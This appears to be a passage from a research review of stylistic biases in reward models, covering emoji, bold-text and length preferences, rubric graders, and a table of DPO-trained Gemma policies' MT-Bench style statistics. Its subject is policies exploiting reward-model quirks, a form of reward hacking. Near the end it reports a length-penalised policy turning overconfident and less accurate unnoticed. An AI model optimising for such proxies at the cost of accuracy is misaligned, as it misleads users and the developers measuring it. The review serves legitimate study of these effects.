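Even more thorough testing may not show whether a correction worked. Lamparth distinguishes the data used to check a correction from the answers that a policy writes after training on the corrected scores. He proves that a successful correction, a substituted bias and an overcorrection can produce identical results on the checking data, even for someone who knows the true quality of every answer. For example, if the test answers contain no emojis, two reward models can have the same accuracy and win rates while one of them strongly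 favours emojis. The difference would appear when a policy began to use emojis.

### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric might prevent stylistic preferences by making a grader check specific criteria rather than judge the answer as a whole. If formatting an answer as a list can affect only one of five equally weighted criteria, it can change the total score by at most a fifth of the maximum. That limit holds only if the grader judges the other four criteria independently. Human raters seem to let an overall impression influence their judgement of accuracy, and a model grader may do the same. Presentation also still decides between answers that tie on every other criterion.

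The evidence on whether rubrics reduce stylistic bias is indirect and mixed. Scoring specific qualities separately didn't remove the advantage of lists in UltraFeedback or ArmoRM's strong preference for bold text, and the two ways of training with rubrics in *Rubric Curriculum RL* had opposite effects on repetitive prose. None of these studies tests the same grader on counterfactual pairs with and without a rubric, which would isolate the rubric's effect. There is also little reason to think model graders without rubrics avoid stylistic bias, since most of the LLM judges researchers have tested favour Markdown.

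### Whether a corrected reward model changes a policy's style

Zhang and colleagues used their two-head reward model to rank existing assistants but didn't train a policy with it. In their ranking, the Llama models fell while the Claude and GPT-4 models rose. Fein and colleagues selected answers with their corrected models but trained no policy on them, and He and colleagues did neither.

Shinoda and colleagues did train policies. They used each reward model to rank five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on the best and worst answers. The table shows the averages per answer on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations.

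| Source of the rankings | Length in characters | Bold markers | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,323 | 14.8 | 0.42 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 21.2 | 0.50 |
| GRM with fixed length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 0.66 |
| GRM with CIRM | 1,511 | 20.1 | 0.49 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 18.6 | 0.24 |
| FsfairX with fixed length penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 | 0.24 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 1,611 | 18.4 | 0.25 |

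CIRM reduced length and bold text slightly with GRM and hardly at all with FsfairX. With both, the policy still used more bold text than before training. The length penalty had a much larger effect. It also reduced the total number of bold markers, partly because shorter answers have less room for them. With GRM, however, the number of bold markers per 1,000 characters rose from 13.8 to 15.3, and exclamation marks also became more common.

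*BiasReducer* provides more recent evidence from reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several of the policy's answers to each prompt. The rewards came from either an original Mistral-7B reward model or an edited version. The edited version made answers less verbose and less flattering while preserving quality, both in training and in best-of-n sampling. This is the most direct evidence here that correcting a reward model can improve a trained policy's tone, but the policies were small and the results don't establish an effect on bold text or lists.

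Lamparth added a length penalty to GRPO, which shortened the policy's answers. But on open-ended questions the policy also became overconfident and less accurate, which a developer who measured only length would have missed.
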